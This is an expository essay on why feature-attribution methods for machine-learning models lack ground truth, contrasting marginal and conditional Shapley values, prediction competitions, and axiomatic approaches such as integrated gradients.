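# Benchmarking attribution methods when no true attributions exist

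## What attribution methods compute, and why trained models come with no true attributions

An attribution method divides the credit for a machine-learning model's output among the things that helped produce it. For example, when a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant will probably default, an attribution method gives each item on the application form, such as income or the number of open bank accounts, a number for its share of that prediction. Engineers use these numbers to debug models, and auditors use them to look for discrimination. A refused applicant may want them to find out what to change.

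A model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number $f(x)$. For a classifier, this number is the score for one class. An attribution is a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d)$, where $\phi_i$ is the credit feature $i$ receives for $f(x)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this notation to compare the main families of methods and concludes that no method is free of assumptions.

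Credit can also go to things other than features. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three kinds of attribution by what receives the credit:

- *Feature attribution* credits parts of the input, such as the words in an email that pushed a spam filter towards its verdict.
- *Data attribution* credits training examples. If the filter flags a genuine invoice, the cause may be a few invoices that somebody labelled as spam by mistake before training.
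- *Component attribution* credits internal parts of the model, such as a single neuron or a whole layer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of component attribution. A language model receives the prompt "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to" and continues with "John". To test whether one attention head (a small unit that moves information between words) contributes to this output, an experimenter runs the model on a prompt with the names swapped, copies the head's activity from that run into the original one, and checks whether the output shifts from "John" towards "Mary". A large shift is evidence that the head contributes under this particular intervention. As Joshi and colleagues note, it does not show that the head is *the* mechanism, since other routes through the network may perform the same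 function, and the effect may not appear on other prompts of the same type.

The basic way to measure the effect of a word, a training email or an attention head is to remove it and see what changes. But something has to replace it. An attention head, for example, must have some activity, which could be set to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt. With training data, the result depends on what other data remains. Deleting one of two identical emails may change nothing, even though deleting both may change a good deal.

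### The quantity and the procedure

Statisticians distinguish the *estimand*, the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, from the *estimator*, a procedure that approximates that quantity from data. Joshi and colleagues apply this distinction to interpretability. For attributions, the estimand is the *definition of attribution*, the exact quantity that the credits are meant to equal.

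Two people may report different average heights for a country because one of them measured too few inhabitants, or because one measured everybody in shoes. A larger sample helps only with the first problem.

Published attribution methods usually combine a definition and an estimator under one name, which makes it hard to see which of the two a dispute is about. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms from one family by how they remove features and, separately, by how they handle a calculation that doubles in size with every added feature (30 features have over a billion subsets). The way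 of removing features is part of the definition, and the shortcut through the calculation is part of the estimator. One can often check the shortcut by comparing its results with those of the full calculation on a small model.

### What the weights leave open

Anyone who has a trained network's files can read every weight, rerun the network on any input and record every intermediate number. But the question "how much did this feature matter?" has no unique answer, because it leaves out what to compare the feature against.

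Even linear models have this problem. In $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_d x_d$, the obvious credit for feature $i$ is $\beta_i x_i$, its weight times its value. As Chen and colleagues point out, this product implicitly compares the feature with zero, whose meaning is often arbitrary. Their example is a model that uses height, weight and gender, and whose output is 10 lower for men. If gender is coded as 0 for men and 1 for women, a man's gender gets a credit of $10 \times 0 = 0$. If the coding is reversed and the constant is adjusted to keep every prediction the same, his gender gets a credit of $-10 \times 1 = -10$.

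If we compare with the average person instead, the coding no longer affects the result. But the average person is half male and half female, unlike anyone in the data. In images, pixels that already match a fixed reference colour cannot get any credit, whatever they depict.

A *baseline* is the reference input, or distribution of inputs, that represents a feature's absence. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that it makes no sense to ask how far a feature is responsible for an output without specifying what the input would have been instead. The weights determine what $f$ returns for every input, but the choice of which inputs to compare comes from outside the model.

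### The Shapley value and a copied feature

A popular family of definitions comes from game theory. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the proceeds of a joint effort. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit $v(S)$ depends on the set $S$ of employees who come to work that day. Let the employees arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the change in profit at the moment of arrival. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that credit over all orders. With $N$ for the set of all employees, the formula is

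$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the value of a group $S$. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The credits add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

To use this on a model, one treats the features as the employees. A model needs all its inputs at once, however, so somebody has to decide what $v(S)$ means when only the features in $S$ are present. Two choices dominate. The *marginal* version (many papers call it "interventional") holds the present features at their values and draws the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones:

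$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The *conditional* version ("observational" in some papers) draws the absent features only from cases that match the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The two versions give the same result when the features are statistically independent, but can differ greatly when they are not. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. In the data, $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$, and each is 0 or 1 with probability one half. The output to explain is $f(1,1) = 1$. The average output is 0.5, so the two features' attributions must sum to $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

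| Features present | $v(S)$, marginal | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one cell. When only $x_2 = 1$ is present, the marginal version draws $x_1$ ignoring $x_2$, gets 0 half the time, and averages to 0.5. The conditional version draws $x_1$ only from cases where $x_2 = 1$, and $x_1$ is always 1 in those cases.

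Two features can be added in two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the value from 0.5 to 1 in both columns, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, the two columns differ. In the marginal column, $x_2$ adds nothing and $x_1$ then adds 0.5, so the average contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ over the two orders are $(0.5, 0)$. In the conditional column, $x_2$ adds 0.5 and $x_1$ then adds nothing, so the averages are $(0.25, 0.25)$.

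Both answers sum to 0.5, and both are exact, so more data or computing power would not change them. The same formula also gives $(1, 0)$ when the baseline is the single input $(0,0)$, and $(0, 0)$ when it is $(1,1)$. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list many such variants from the literature. Under the theorem behind the method, only one rule meets certain conditions, but they argue that the variants make this uniqueness meaningless for models.

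Comparing $f$ with a second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, shows the drawback of each version. The two models return the same output on every input that occurs. Their marginal values differ, $(0.5, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 0.5)$ for $g$, but only because computing them involves running the models on $(0,1)$, an input that never occurs. The conditional values use only realistic inputs, but they are $(0.25, 0.25)$ for both models, so nobody could learn from them which feature each formula contains.

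The history of SHAP, the software that made Shapley attributions popular, shows how easily a definition can be mistaken for an estimator. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined their quantity in 2017 with conditional expectations, found these hard to compute, and used marginal ones as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal quantity was the right one from the start, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation were moving away from the right quantity. Whether the same numbers are a rough estimate or the correct answer therefore depends on which definition is used.

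### Truth about the data and truth about the model

The dispute arises because "true attribution" can describe either the process that generated the data or the features that influence a model's prediction. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a model that looks for cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The cancer centre puts a small timestamp on its images and supplies most of the cancer cases, so the timestamp predicts cancer in the data. A trained model may rely on the timestamp, or it may rely on the medical signs alone, as a doctor would. An account of the model should highlight the timestamp only if the model relies on it. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, draw the same distinction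 and choose the features that influence the model's prediction, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

Janzing and colleagues agree. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program, and count only the entered numbers as causes of the output. Overwriting the copied feature $x_2$ in the input to $f$ doesn't change the output, so $x_2$ should get zero credit.

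Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the application. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but deliberately leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues think this can be useful, since a model can rely on proxies for a sensitive attribute that its designers removed. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a fault, because an auditor who requires that a feature play no role may wrongly conclude that a compliant model uses it.

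Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment for each kind of truth. For truth to the model, they fitted a logistic regression to records from a lending site and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features, one at a time in ranked order, with their averages and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The marginal ranking lowered the log odds much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test measured the marginal definition itself. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly this amount.

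One experiment took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. It then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that keeps few features and tends to pick one from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. The reference answer was the simulated biology, regardless of which genes the fitted model used. Part of the difference came from the Lasso, though. An Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, spread the credit even under the marginal definition.

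The kind of truth an attribution can capture can also depend on access to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a system that estimates attributions from only the data and the model's predictions. The system cannot run the model on new inputs, so its attributions can at best be true of the data.

Even after a definition is chosen, its values can be hard to compute. Marginal values are fairly easy to approximate by sampling. Conditional values require cases that match the present features, and if a person's height is recorded as 5.879 feet, there may be no other matching case. Researchers then fit another model to estimate the conditional expectations. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey that this model's error is hard to measure, because the true conditional expectations are unknown outside very simple cases such as synthetic data. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, when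 a feature is removed by hand from real data, whatever replaces it may introduce artefacts or produce an input unlike any in the training data.

Even "data" and "model" are coarse labels. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) take the simplest case and ask what it means for a feature to have *no* importance. They find several definitions in use, and the copied-feature example distinguishes most of them. Suppose the real-world outcome $y$ always equals $x_1$, so $f$ predicts it perfectly.

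| A feature is irrelevant if... | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f$ never changes when it changes | relevant | irrelevant |
| it is statistically independent of $y$ | relevant | relevant |
| it adds no information about $y$ beyond the other feature | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| the best possible predictor does as well without it | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| changing it in the world leaves $y$ as it was | unknown | unknown |

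By the definitions in the third and fourth rows, even $x_1$, the only feature in the formula, is irrelevant because $x_2$ could replace it. (The conditional Shapley value gives each feature 0.25 rather than zero because it also counts the order in which that feature is added first.) The last row is undetermined because the data do not show what causes what. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes an assumed causal structure in the definition, so the credits depend on that assumption. In a linear model with two features, the credits equal the marginal values if a common cause produces the correlation, and the conditional values if the features influence each other in a cycle.

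Raskutti and colleagues treat each row of such a table as a different scientific question, with no single quantity that all the rows estimate. They advise benchmarking methods against one another only if the methods have been shown to estimate the same quantity.

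## Why competitions settle disputes about prediction but not about the definition of attribution

Suppose two analysts at a bank disagree about how to predict loan defaults. One uses a linear model and the other uses a neural network. They can settle the dispute without agreeing at all on why people default. Each writes down predictions for the same thousand loans, and two years later they count the mistakes.

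Machine learning researchers have made this procedure standard practice. Donoho (2017) describes it in *50 Years of Data Science*, using the computational linguist Mark Liberman's name for it, the *common task framework*. A public training dataset lists the features and the correct label for each case. Enrolled competitors use it to build rules that predict the label. A referee then runs each rule on test data that no competitor has seen and reports the score. Netflix ran a well-known contest of this kind to predict its users' film choices, and the winning team received $1 million.

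### How the framework settles a dispute

Donoho, following Liberman, traces the framework to a crisis in machine translation. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research and concluded that the glamour of linguistic theory had distracted researchers from how badly their systems translated. Funding nearly disappeared for decades. The field revived when a group at IBM began training translation systems on Canadian parliamentary records, which exist in both English and French. In the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted the framework for machine translation, and the standards institute NIST prepared the hidden test data and acted as referee.

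From then on, a translation system could win without any theory of language. Progress was also easier to see. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers who used to get new results twice a year could now evaluate their experiments every hour.

Rodu and Baiocchi (2020), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, list five features of the framework. Each one closes off a way for the losing side to keep arguing:

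- *Curated data in a repository.* Anyone can enter without first spending years collecting data.
- *Static data.* Everyone works from the same cases, so nobody can put a better score down to better data.
- *A well-defined task*, such as predicting $y$ from $x$ for new cases. Competitors can't each answer a different question and all claim success.
- *An agreed metric*, such as mean squared error. It turns thousands of hits and misses into one number, and so into a ranking.
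- *Evaluation data that the competitors have not seen.* A rule can't win by memorising the answers.

Researchers most often relax the last feature. Outside the major competitions, as Rodu and Baiocchi note, people usually have the test data and enforce the rules themselves. Even a properly hidden test set becomes less reliable over time, because competitors adjust their models after each score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) points out that the usual confidence bounds assume a model chosen independently of the test data, and repeated feedback breaks that assumption.

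All five features depend on a test set with a label for each case, which prediction problems already have. In a problem like loan default, the label records whether the applicant repaid, an event that does not depend on what the competitors believe about income, character or neural networks. Rodu and Baiocchi call judging algorithms by their predictions *outcome reasoning*. They compare it to an economy with money, because predictions give all models a common currency. Comparing models by their internal workings is like barter, because each pair of models needs its own slow negotiation.

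### What a leaderboard leaves open

Even for prediction, Rodu and Baiocchi think a competition justifies only the claim that algorithm A performs better than algorithm B on these datasets. It doesn't justify putting A to use, since that depends on how A performs on data nobody has yet.

Efron (2020) illustrates the gap in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*. He trained a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) to recognise prostate cancer patients from the activity of 6,033 genes in 102 men, 52 of whom had the disease. When he divided the men at random into a training half and a test half, the forest made one mistake on 51 test cases. When he instead trained on the men with the lowest ID numbers and tested on those with the highest, it made 12. Efron suspects that the researchers collected the samples in roughly that order and that their methods changed slightly over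 time. A random split hides such drift because it puts early and late samples in both halves.

Rodu and Baiocchi argue that people should deploy an algorithm based on its results alone only if the problem meets four conditions. Stakeholders must be able to compare predictions with outcomes after deployment (*measurement*), update the algorithm quickly enough for this to help (*adaptability*), and tolerate the errors that accumulate in the meantime (*resilience*). They must also accept an algorithm that may contradict their beliefs about the process or their moral views about how to reach a decision (*agnosis*). Recommending films usually meets all four conditions.

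Their main example of failure is a court that holds a contest for software to predict reoffending. Company A wins with an extremely complex algorithm. Company C comes third with a linear regression that it is willing to publish. If the court now imprisons everyone whom A's algorithm rates as high-risk, it will never learn which of them would not have reoffended, so measurement fails. Agnosis fails too, because a defendant who faces prison is owed a reason. Explaining what produced the high rating requires an attribution, and the contest did not test attributions.

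Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the general point as a piece of logic:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I.$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $I$ for the conclusion to be drawn, and $A$ for the assumptions needed to reach it. More ambitious conclusions need more assumptions. Concluding that a model will have the same error rate on new cases of the same kind requires a large enough test set, drawn independently from one population and not used to build the model. Concluding that the model is good at a broader task also requires the benchmark to represent that task (*content validity*) and the result to hold on other versions of the task (*external validity*). Choosing a model for practical use requires a metric that reflects how serious its different mistakes are.

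Their weather example shows how the last assumption can fail. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several measures of the benchmark WeatherBench. But it often produces blurry forecasts at longer horizons, since smoothing hedges against uncertainty. The common metrics also tend to penalise missed storms too lightly. An energy company planning for high winds could therefore do badly by choosing the top-ranked model.

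Model rankings on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, have held up better than accuracies when the data changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt the test set by following the original procedure, models did about 11–14% worse on the new images but kept their order. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period from scratch on a deliberately different dataset. The designs came out in the same order, with roughly the same relative improvements. In an article for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that benchmarks have reliably produced only rankings, since accuracies change even between similar datasets.

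The reason rankings are so stable is less clear. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) starts from the observation that models agree with one another more often than their accuracies imply. If so, their accuracies on two test sets must follow a straight line unless the sets differ greatly.

Hardt argues that this stability does not extend to language-model benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models can change the order of the top models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, find that existing benchmarks give contradictory rankings even when they test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same training for the benchmark before testing it, because some models have in effect already trained for it.

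### Reference values need a definition

With attributions, a problem arises earlier. Suppose a referee wants to hold a contest for attribution methods, with the same public data, enrolled competitors and hidden test set.

1. To score a submitted attribution, the referee has to compare it with reference values.
2. No event supplies them. A loan eventually defaults or doesn't, but nothing ever happens that reveals income's share of the prediction.
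3. The referee therefore has to calculate the reference values or construct a case in which they follow from the design. Either way, the referee needs a rule for what counts as the right credit, and that rule is a definition of attribution.
4. The score then measures how far a submission lies from the values of that definition. It can't show whether the definition was a good one, because every submission would be scored by the same rule even if the rule were a bad one.

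In the copied-feature example from the previous section, the model returns $x_1$, and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. The marginal definition gives the credits $(0.5, 0)$, and the conditional definition gives $(0.25, 0.25)$. Suppose one competitor submits an exact calculation of the marginal values, while another uses an unreliable method and submits $(0.35, 0.15)$. The referee scores each submission by its straight-line distance from the reference values. If those are the conditional values, the exact marginal submission has an error of $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.25^2} \approx 0.35$.

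| Submission | Error if the reference is marginal | Error if the reference is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5, 0)$, exact | 0 | 0.35 |
| $(0.35, 0.15)$, noisy | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The exact method wins the first contest and loses the second. Nothing about either method has changed between the columns.

The noisy method can rank first even if the referee doesn't fully adopt the conditional definition. Reference values of the form $(0.5 - t,\ t)$ run from the marginal values at $t = 0$ to the conditional ones at $t = 0.25$. The noisy method ranks first once $t$ exceeds 0.075, which is halfway between the two submissions.

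More test cases would not settle the dispute over the definition. The only other input in the data is $(0, 0)$, where the definitions give $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(-0.25, -0.25)$, which are just as far apart. Hiding the reference values would stop competitors from copying them, but it would not show whether the values are correct.

The same applies to credit for internal components. A public contest for circuits, such as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also requires a choice of what replaces a component's activity when the component is removed.

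Referees who define attribution differently can still rank methods the same way, as they do when the features are statistically independent and the marginal and conditional values coincide. How often the choice of definition changes the ranking on real data is an empirical question. But even if two referees always agreed, that would show only that choosing between their definitions didn't affect the ranking. A particular user might need a definition that neither referee used.

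### Is prediction really different?

Organisers of prediction contests also make choices. Pavão's *How to judge a competition* discusses several, including the metric, the size of the test set and the way to combine scores. The choice of metric can reverse a ranking here too. Suppose a bank makes five loans, loses nothing on four and loses $10,000 on the fifth. One forecaster predicted a loss of zero on every loan and another predicted $2,000 on every loan. The first has the smaller average absolute error ($2,000 against $3,200), but the second has the smaller average squared error (16 against 20, measuring losses in thousands of dollars).

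One could object that prediction contests also rest on a convention, because choosing a metric is like choosing a definition of attribution. This is partly right. Nobody can foresee which loan will fail, so the best available forecast is a summary of the possible losses, and the choice of metric determines which summary forecasters should report. Squared error rewards those who report the mean, and absolute error rewards those who report the median.

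Still, the bank's five losses are the same under both metrics, so anyone who dislikes the organisers' choice can calculate another score from the same forecasts and losses. A forecaster who somehow got every loss right would win under both metrics. In the copied-feature example, no attribution can be right under both definitions, because no pair of numbers equals both $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$. Changing the definition therefore changes which answers count as errors, while changing the metric changes how heavily each kind of error is weighted.

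The contrast between prediction and attribution weakens when labels are opinions rather than events, because the correct answer then depends on a convention, much as attributions do. ImageNet's labels come from crowd workers, who had to settle on one label for each photograph, and Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible labels. The ImageNet challenge compensates by allowing five guesses per image. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", a model is marked fully correct if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", but wrong if it makes five sensible guesses about a dog in the street, including two other breeds of schnauzer.

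The convention appears to matter little for ImageNet's rankings. When experts supplied several labels per image, the gaps between models shrank but the order held. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept the rankings as a sign of progress, but advise against reading ImageNet scores as error rates for image classification in general. An organiser of an attribution contest can't assume that the rankings will be as stable, because in the copied-feature example the ranking changes with the convention.

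Another approach would be to turn attributions into predictions. *Explanation, Prediction, And Causality* (Watts, Beck and colleagues) argues that causal claims in social science necessarily make predictions and can fairly be judged by them. It recommends the common task framework as a model. Attributions can imply predictions too. The marginal credits of $(0.5, 0)$ imply that overwriting $x_2$ will not change the output. The conditional credits imply that someone who learns only that $x_2 = 1$ should raise their estimate of the output from 0.5 to 1.

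A referee could test both predictions, and both would come true, because each definition passes the test that matches it. The referee would still have to choose which test to run, and the contest can't settle that choice. But the choice of test is easier to discuss than the choice of formula, since people may well know whether they want to change an input or guess an output from partial information.

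### Reading attributions off the winner

A referee can't replace reference values by holding an ordinary prediction contest and seeing which features the most accurate model relies on, because models that use different features can predict almost equally well. In Efron's random forest for cancer data, 348 genes had positive importance scores. He removed the top gene, trained a new forest, and got no errors on the 51 test cases. He then removed all 348 and again got no errors, with a forest that used 364 other genes. After he removed all 712, another forest made one error.

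These forests have no genes in common and predict about equally well, so a biologist can't use their accuracy to determine which genes matter. Likewise, a model that returns $x_1$ and one that returns $x_2$ would tie in any prediction contest on the data with the copied feature.

Efron uses "attribution" differently, to mean assigning statistical significance to individual predictors. In a study of 812 very sick newborn babies, for example, a logistic regression found that six of eleven measurements were significantly associated with survival. Attribution in this sense is a claim about a population of babies. It doesn't divide the model's output for one baby among the measurements, and a significant predictor need not account for much of any particular output.

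Efron argues that attribution in his sense is harder than prediction because it needs more evidence. He imagines a study with $N_0$ irrelevant genes and $N_1$ relevant ones, all with the same effect size. As $N_0$ grows, accurate prediction requires $N_1$ to grow only like $\sqrt{N_0}$, whereas effective attribution requires it to grow in proportion to $N_0$. Leaving constants aside, 10,000 irrelevant genes call for roughly 100 relevant ones for prediction and 10,000 for attribution. Prediction needs fewer because a rule can add up many weak signals without separating the real ones from the rest, while attribution has to identify the individual genes.

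In Efron's imaginary study, each gene's effect size is either zero or nonzero, so a referee could simulate such data, ask competitors for lists of relevant genes, and count the mistakes. The difficulty there is a lack of evidence about a well-defined quantity. In the copied-feature example, the formula and the data are fully known, yet people still disagree about the attributions.

### Why simulated truths work for causal effects

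Contests to estimate causal effects are a useful comparison because they also lack recorded answers. The effect of a drug on a patient is the difference between the patient's outcomes with and without the drug, and nobody observes both.

Organisers can get around this by simulating outcomes. They take real patients' records, write a formula that generates both outcomes for each patient, and give competitors only one of the two. Since the organisers know the other, they can calculate the true effect and score the estimates against it. The data challenges of the Atlantic Causal Inference Conference have used this approach.

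Simulation works here because the competitors agree beforehand to estimate the quantity the organisers name. This could be the average effect over all patients or the average over those who took the drug. The two may differ, but nobody treats them as rival theories of what an effect is.

The quantity also has a meaning outside the simulation, because an experiment can estimate it. Rodu and Baiocchi describe a website that shows each visitor one of three adverts. The site can't observe how that visitor would have responded to the other two. But if it chooses adverts at random, so that every visitor has some chance of seeing each one, it can estimate the average effect for visitors of a given kind.

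Simulation can't guarantee that the winner will do well on real patients, whose outcomes don't follow a formula the organisers wrote. This is a serious concern about external validity, and it applies to prediction contests too. Competitors who lose on simulated patients may complain that the simulation was unrealistic, but they have no grounds to complain that the referee meant something else by "effect".

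The main problem in medical research is that doctors can't observe how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment. Attribution researchers don't have this problem, because anyone with access to a model can rerun it with different inputs. But even when every output is known, the marginal and conditional definitions give different attributions.

### What a competition can still do

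Once people agree on the definition of a quantity, disputes about how best to estimate it are technical and can have clear winners. Efron recalls that in 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that, for normally distributed data, the mean absolute deviation estimates a standard error more efficiently than the root mean square. In 1920 Ronald Fisher proved that the root mean square was better than the mean absolute deviation and every other estimator. He could prove this because both men were trying to estimate the same quantity.

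Attribution methods often have no such proof, and a competition can take its place. For example, conditional Shapley values are infeasible to calculate exactly with many features, so they are commonly estimated by averaging over a random sample of the orders in which features can be added. With the copied feature, a single random order gives either $(0.5, 0)$ or $(0, 0.5)$, each 0.35 away from the correct $(0.25, 0.25)$. The typical error falls to about 0.035 with 100 random orders and to 0.0035 with 10,000. A referee who has settled on the conditional definition could fairly rank this method against others that use the same amount of computation.

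However, a single submission may not be enough to tell the two methods apart. Half the time, the shortcut with one random order returns $(0.5, 0)$, which is also the exact answer under the marginal definition. The two submissions would then be identical, even though the first is a crude estimate of the right quantity and the second is an exact calculation of a different one. The referee can distinguish the methods by asking for more computation, which will shrink the first method's error towards zero but leave the second's at 0.35.

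On real data, an error that persists as more orders are sampled can also come from errors in the extra model that estimates the conditional expectations. The scores look the same in both cases, so the referee has to read the method's formula to find out whether the method estimates the agreed quantity inaccurately or estimates a different one.

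## The view that axioms should choose the definition

A contest between attribution methods can't determine what attribution means, so somebody has to choose a definition beforehand. One proposal is to list the properties that every acceptable attribution must have and keep only the definitions that satisfy them. Economists use this approach to divide the cost of a shared project among the people who use it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied it to neural networks and called the properties *axioms*.

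Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they distrusted the available tests. In one test, an experimenter scrambles the pixels that an attribution ranks highest and measures how far the network's score falls. But the score may fall only because the scrambled image is unlike anything in the training data. In another test, a person draws a box around the object in a photograph and measures how much of the credit lies inside it. But a network may recognise a cabbage butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and an accurate attribution would then put credit outside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no test that separated three possible causes of an odd result: the altered data, a flaw in the model and a flaw in the attribution method. They claim that axioms rule out only the last of these.

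### The axioms

Let $\phi_i(f, x, x')$ be the credit that feature $i$ receives when the input is $x$ and the baseline is $x'$. These are the main axioms:

- *Completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency: $\sum_i \phi_i(f, x, x') = f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Sensitivity*: if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$, and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $\phi_i \neq 0$.
- *Dummy*: if changing feature $i$ never changes $f$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
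- *Implementation invariance*: if $f(z) = g(z)$ for every input $z$, then $f$ and $g$ have the same attributions.
- *Linearity*: $\phi_i(af + bg) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.

The axioms exclude several popular methods, even though they sound harmless. The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Take $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The output changes by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient gives the only feature no credit and violates sensitivity.

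Implementation invariance excludes DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a network one layer at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks:

$$f = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\bigr), \qquad g = \max\bigl(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\bigr).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ return the same output for every input. At each unit, DeepLIFT multiplies the credits by the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its input. For the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the last unit's input in $f$ goes from $-1$ to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one half and the credits are $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the last unit's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so the ratio is one and the credits are $(2, -1)$. Rewriting a network can therefore change its explanation without changing its outputs.

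### Integrated gradients

The gradient fails because it uses the slope at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, *integrated gradients*, collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

For example, take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on the line, so

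$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The same calculation also gives $x_2$ one half, and the credits add up to the change in the output, $1 - 0 = 1$.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, usually 20 to 300 of them. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the credits add up to roughly $f(x) - f(x')$ and using more points if they don't. This tests the numerical estimate but not the choice of path, since every path from the baseline to the input gives the same total. For example, if we raise $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then raise $x_2$, the product stays at zero during the first step, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1.

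A *path method* adds up slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. All path methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance. Symmetry rules out the path with a corner, because that path gives the two features credits of 0 and 1 even though swapping them leaves $x_1 x_2$ unchanged.

### What the uniqueness theorems prove

The argument for axioms would be strongest if only one method satisfied them. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states such a theorem for functions $v$ that assign a number to each set of players. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies dummy, efficiency, linearity and anonymity (relabelling the players only relabels their credits).

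The proof starts from a simple game whose value is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ are dummies and get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so each must get $1/|T|$. Every function $v$ is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so linearity determines the credits in every other game. The product $x_1 x_2$ with a baseline of zero is a game of this kind, since its value is 1 only when both features are present. The Shapley value therefore gives each feature one half, as integrated gradients did.

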